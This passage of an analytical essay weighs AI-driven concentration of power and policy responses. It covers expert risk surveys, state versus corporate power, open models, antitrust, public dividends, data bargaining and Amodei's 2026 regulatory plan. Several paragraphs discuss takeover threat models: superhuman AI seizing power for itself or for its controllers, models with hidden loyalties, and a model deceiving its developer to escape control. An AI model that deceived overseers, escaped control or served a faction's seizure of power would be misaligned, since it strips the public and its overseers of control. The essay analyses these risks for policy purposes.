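Concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

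These were the five most severe risks if governments and companies took no further measures against them:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Power centralisation came fourth, but the differences at the top are tiny. The experts thought practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from it to 11%. When all the experts, whatever their field, named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often, at 26.8%.

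The category was much broader than a dictatorship that nobody can remove. It included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the threshold for catastrophe could be a million deaths, \$100 billion in financial losses, or harm to society on the scale of "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Investors in Alphabet lost five times the financial threshold on paper in one day in October 2026. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally bad, and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to count. The 18% and Forethought's 23% are therefore estimates of different events. The survey does show that many AI experts rank concentrated power alongside cyberattacks and weapons, which one writer's estimate cannot show.

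### Governments and rivals

Governments have courts, police and armies, and companies have to obey the law. When the United States ordered a leading AI model offline in the summer of 2026, its maker complied. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could take over a country, at least while AI is about as capable as it is now.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives the best reply. The police will increasingly need AI to catch criminals who use AI, and armies will need it to defend against other armies' AI. If one company's systems became much better than all others, the state would have to rely on that company's AI for protection against that same AI. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons. Both scenarios depend on how quickly a company's lead grows, which nobody knows yet.

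A government may also choose not to use its power to restrain companies. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September 2026. The commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

But a government strong enough to restrain the companies is a better safeguard against corporate power than against concentrated power in general. A reader of Cotra's essay thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a corporate takeover, and that it would give the executive branch a great deal of control over what the most advanced AI is trained to do. This view fits Forethought's estimates. Hadshar likewise warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to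 seize power and easier for officials to do so.

Competition between companies might help instead, since the leading developers have stayed close together so far. But Cotra argues that even a short lead could become decisive once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to take the possibility seriously. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that he named it as one of three ways the development of superintelligence could end. His remark suggests that people inside the industry don't regard the idea as absurd, though it isn't evidence that one company will dominate.

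Rivals that stay equally powerful can protect themselves from each other without protecting the people under them. Orwell expected something similar of countries with the atom bomb. Two states with equally good AI armies could each be controlled by a dozen people. Rivalry would still make both regimes less likely to last, because each might bring down the other.

Rivalry also has risks. Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves companies less time to make their AI safe, and Hadshar accepts that a single developer would feel less pressure to cut corners. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers, and fewer people would have the means to make biological weapons. The likelihood of these dangers is a factual question, but people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much risk of war is worth accepting to avoid a risk of tyranny.

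### Prosperous subjects and disobedient machines

Evidence that power is becoming concentrated doesn't show that catastrophe will follow. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the steps by which a failure could lead to an existential outcome, and insist that each step needs its own support. They count the disempowerment of humanity as existential only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't establish such a loss, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

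It is correct to call concentrated power a catastrophe only if it is permanent, and this rules out most complaints about AI and power, including those about a rich company with half the market. But nobody can observe permanence in advance, and a society that waited for proof would get it only when it was too late to act. It makes more sense to watch whether society could still recover, for example whether courts can still overrule the people who control AI, and whether somebody other than the ruler could switch the systems off.

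Permanent rule might also be pleasant. Hadshar lists several reasons to think so, although she doesn't find them convincing. AI could make everyone richer than today's richest people, if the rulers allowed it. Dictators often repress their subjects because they fear losing power, and a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to. The people in charge might also be unusually able, or have taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

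She replies that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that secure rulers could break any promise that became inconvenient. Those are claims about facts, and the history of dictators offers some evidence for them. But if the rulers kept every promise and fed, housed and entertained everyone for ever, no further evidence could settle whether the result was a catastrophe. Some people would call it a success, while others would object that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as a catastrophe, since their definition covers people who have permanently lost control of their future but remain alive and prosperous.

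The rulers might also turn out not to control the AI. In a forum post about their report on coups, Davidson and colleagues say the danger of superhuman AI seizing power for itself is very similar to the danger of it seizing power for the small group that controls it. If alignment fails, the owners could lose everything along with everyone else. Hadshar points out that this might deter them from trying to take over, since an AI that helped them could turn on them afterwards. Forethought assumed that AI obeys, so its 23% figure excludes this possibility.

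Another forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, mentions two objections to treating takeover by people and takeover by AI as separate dangers. The first is that people and AI systems will probably both be seeking power in most takeovers, so it will be hard to tell at the time which is winning. The second is that it may not matter which wins, because most of the value of the future is lost either way.

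The first complaint is about facts, and it seems fair. Both dangers become worse when a country gives control of its army to AI systems whose real aims outsiders can't check, so a government can worry about that without deciding who would end up in control. The second complaint depends on what people value. Davidson and colleagues think that a single person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. A human ruler would probably share some of other people's concerns, but might also be spiteful, which an AI with unrelated goals would have no reason to be.

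## Proposals for keeping power spread, and what they cost

One way to stop a few people from gaining lasting control through AI is to let everyone have it. But some models can find flaws in software, and future ones might help somebody make a biological weapon, so a single malicious user could do great harm. Restricting such models to a few trusted users reduces that risk but gives those users more power over everyone else.

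Suppose each person with access to a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it for a devastating attack. If a million people have access, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 63%. If only 200 have it, the chance is 0.02%, but those 200 could spy on or attack people who had nothing comparable to defend themselves with. If better defences stopped 999 of every 1,000 attacks, a million people could have the model and the chance of a successful attack in a year would be about 0.1%.

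Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on defences of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments would struggle to limit who has powerful models, because the knowledge needed to train them is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Limits would also make society depend on a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the places where attacks do damage, for example with better email filters.

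Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to favour defensive technologies from the start. His examples in *My techno-optimism* (2023) include air filters that stop airborne disease and software with mathematically proved security. People who are hard to attack have less need of a powerful protector. Early farmers who were better off under a greedy elite than among bandits might not have needed the elite if they had had cheap walls. But in a 2025 follow-up, Buterin also suggested preparing a way to slow AI development in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

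Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or stop its users from removing the safeguards. They thought developers could provide many of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as giving researchers supervised access.

The disagreement depends largely on whether defence can keep up, which probably varies with the danger. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate millions of people against a new virus that quickly.

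Cyberattacks in late 2026 show some of the harm that can come from spreading AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many would have happened without it.

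The British agency found that attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to AI models, so a ban on open release would have stopped only some of the attackers. It also said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what defence could achieve, but people may not follow that practice. A bakery without any IT staff, for example, may well leave its till software out of date.

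### Competition law and the right to switch

Competition authorities can interrupt the loop in which money buys compute, compute improves models and better models earn more money. They can block mergers, ban contracts that shut out rivals or break up a company. In 1956 the telephone company AT&T settled an American antitrust case by licensing its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that this led to lasting growth in innovation in other industries, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors out. Similarly, forcing AI companies to share their methods might help a drug company more than a rival developer that can't get chips.

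The case took seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed. Rules that make switching easier could work sooner. Since 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when they change carriers, and a similar rule could let people move an AI agent's memory of them to a competitor. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere. But a right to switch achieves little if only one company offers a good agent, and making an agent's memory easy to move may also make it easier to steal.

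Competition law can also obstruct safety. If the leading developers agreed to slow down together, they might break the law, because competitors who agree to limit output usually form a cartel. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an antitrust exemption for talks about slowing down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, rejected the idea in a Bloomberg interview reported in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He said that OpenAI and Anthropic formed a duopoly, and that they had a basic duty to make their products safe without getting anything in return. An exemption that covered only safety, with officials present, would be harder to abuse, but it would still let a few companies decide together how fast AI improves.

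### Open models and public computing

Open-weight models make people less dependent on a supplier and let other companies build on them. David Sacks pointed out that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, took the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He argued that treating such models as stolen goods would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI.

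Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models are enough. The best closed models have so far been several months ahead of open ones and may stay ahead, and making money from an open model may still take a lot of capital.

Public computing is meant to help people who lack that capital. Britain's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. OpenAI was using roughly 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A public computer therefore can't make universities into serious competitors, but it could let them check companies' claims and train smaller models. The government might also deny its critics time on the machine. Committees of scientists could prevent this by choosing the projects, as they already do for the colliders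 that particle physicists share because no single university could afford one.

### A share of the profits

A public fund that owned part of the AI industry could pay everyone a dividend. This would replace some lost wages, but it wouldn't give people the bargaining power that workers have when they can withhold their labour.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Voters then elected a governor who had promised to pay the full amount, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required.

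The dividend might also be small. If a fund owned 10% of companies worth \$20 trillion and paid out 4% of its value each year, each of 340 million Americans would get about \$235 a year. The fund would have to own much more, or AI companies would have to become far more valuable, before the dividend could replace a wage.

Somebody also has to vote the fund's shares. If ministers do, the fund spreads money but gives the state more control over AI. Individual accounts avoid giving the state that control. Anthropic proposed "capital accounts" in June 2026, along with wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But people who save through investment or pension funds usually have no say in how the shares are voted.

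### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and other producers of information to bargain with AI companies as a group. Information is cheap to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Once it is public, everyone can use it, but those with the most capital can profit most. Under the proposal, trusted organisations would receive the information and negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting on behalf of its producers.

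Weaker parties can combine to restore the balance of power, which is the fourth way Emerson describes. Suppose an AI company uses the archives of 100 newspapers. Losing one archive would cost it \$100,000 a year, because the others are nearly as good, but losing all 100 would cost it \$100 million. The papers could get at most \$10 million between them by bargaining separately, but could ask for up to \$100 million if they bargained together.

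American songwriters and music publishers have licensed their music collectively to broadcasters and venues since 1914, through ASCAP. The government sued ASCAP under antitrust law and has restricted its licensing since 1941. Groups that bargain collectively over data could face similar legal trouble, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare such bargaining lawful. They acknowledge that workers' groups could become harmful cartels.

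Withholding their archives would give the newspapers less bargaining power if the AI company had already copied them, or could train on text written by its own models. Licence fees could even help the largest AI companies, which can afford them more easily than start-ups can. To avoid this, Vincent and colleagues suggest that the groups make some data free to everyone except market leaders. The researchers don't estimate how much the groups could win. Data bargaining would also do little for a warehouse worker whose replacement learned the job without the worker's data.

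### Limits on presidents and chief executives

Sharing money and models more widely doesn't stop a president from using an obedient AI system against opponents. The report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues recommends building AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and auditing them for hidden loyalties. Requiring several independent people to approve changes to military AI would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide when they disobey. American nuclear missile crews have a similar safeguard, since one officer can't launch a missile alone. The approval rule would fail if one person could appoint all the approvers.

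The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain forms of social scoring, but it doesn't cover military or national security uses, which matter most in a coup.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a broader system of checks and balances. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, states and businesses, and want each to limit the others' power. They mean that AI has effects previously associated with organised human institutions, not that it is a person. Treating AI this way could help lawyers notice decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, but it could also give organisations an excuse. If a ministry's software wrongly refuses a benefit, the ministry should have to answer for the mistake because it chose to use the software.

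### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for laws on the most advanced AI. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
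2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access that employees have, as bank examiners do.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.
5. An agency would hold back models that became too capable for their safeguards.

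Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he says that rules for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations would reach well beyond the leading companies, which could pay the costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

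If tests, audits and reports cost each company \$20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns \$500 million and 0.1% for one that earns \$20 billion. European privacy law had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated.

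However, Anthropic had already proposed exempting most start-ups. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover a company only if it passed the $10^{25}$ computing threshold and also either had over \$500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent over \$1 billion a year on AI research. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Large customers might, for example, demand the same audits from every supplier. Still, Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that uses the computing threshold alone.

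EconoTimes also puts the leading models at about $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred times the threshold. But Kaplan says some of Anthropic's leading 2026 models took less than a tenth of that. If training becomes more efficient, smaller companies could build dangerous models without reaching the threshold. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually be needed, but this could cover the small developers whom Sacks wants to protect.

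Other parts of the plan would mostly restrain the leaders. Evaluators inside a company could tell outsiders what the company can do before it sells anything, and limits on ability would affect the most advanced developers first. The power to block training could stop a leader from pulling further ahead, but it could also protect a leader whose models are already approved from newcomers still waiting for approval.

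The effect of the waiting period depends on who has to wait. Take the earlier example of two companies three months apart, whose AI eventually makes their research four times as fast. If both have to wait 90 days, the leader still gets three months of faster research before its rival does, so its lead grows as much as it would without the rule, only later. If the rule covers only the most advanced model, the rival can start using its own model just as the leader's wait ends, and the gap stops growing.

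The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems during that time. These delays are a real burden for a company that had just sold shares to the public, and they count against the idea that it only wants to burden others. The shorter wait suggests that commercial pressure still limits what it will do alone.

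AI safety advocates had made almost the opposite complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October. They thought it was too easy on Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over \$1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI.

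Sacks accuses Anthropic of capturing regulation by burdening its rivals, and Hashim accuses it of doing so by keeping its own rules weak. Hashim's charge fits the October draft better. But Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, and Amodei's November plan would generally let states set stricter rules and wouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. Those changes remove much of the basis for Hashim's charge.

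One reason to make models hard to block is that a president who could stop any training run could use that power to punish a company for disobedience. The June framework suggests letting the agency act only through the courts, only for listed violations, and by the same standards for every company. Each of these safeguards would also slow the government down when it is trying to stop a dangerous model.

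The framework has a more basic gap. Its four categories of risk are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The incidents a company must report include a model that deceives its developer to escape control. That description wouldn't cover a model that deceived the public on its developer's orders, or one that staff had made personally loyal to the chief executive with the chief executive's approval. The evaluators that the plan would place inside companies could find such models, but only if somebody asks them to look.

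### Law and proposals in December 2026

Most of these ideas are still proposals:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and tests for frontier models | Law in California and New York |
| Strict product liability for AI in the EU | Begins on 9 December |
| FRONTIER Act, with standards for evaluators | Before Congress since July |
| Waiting period before AI helps build AI | Proposed, with a voluntary 14 days at Anthropic |
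| Licensed testing and a power to block training | Proposed |
| Antitrust exemption for talks on slowing down | Proposed |
| Legal protection for data bargaining | Proposed |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Proposed |

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without letting officials choose who may build AI. But a court can award damages only while it has authority over the company, so liability is a poor remedy once a company has seized power.

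Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American federal AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but they would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The government can already cut off a model, as it showed with an export-control order in the summer of 2026. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that they can't be arbitrary or secret.
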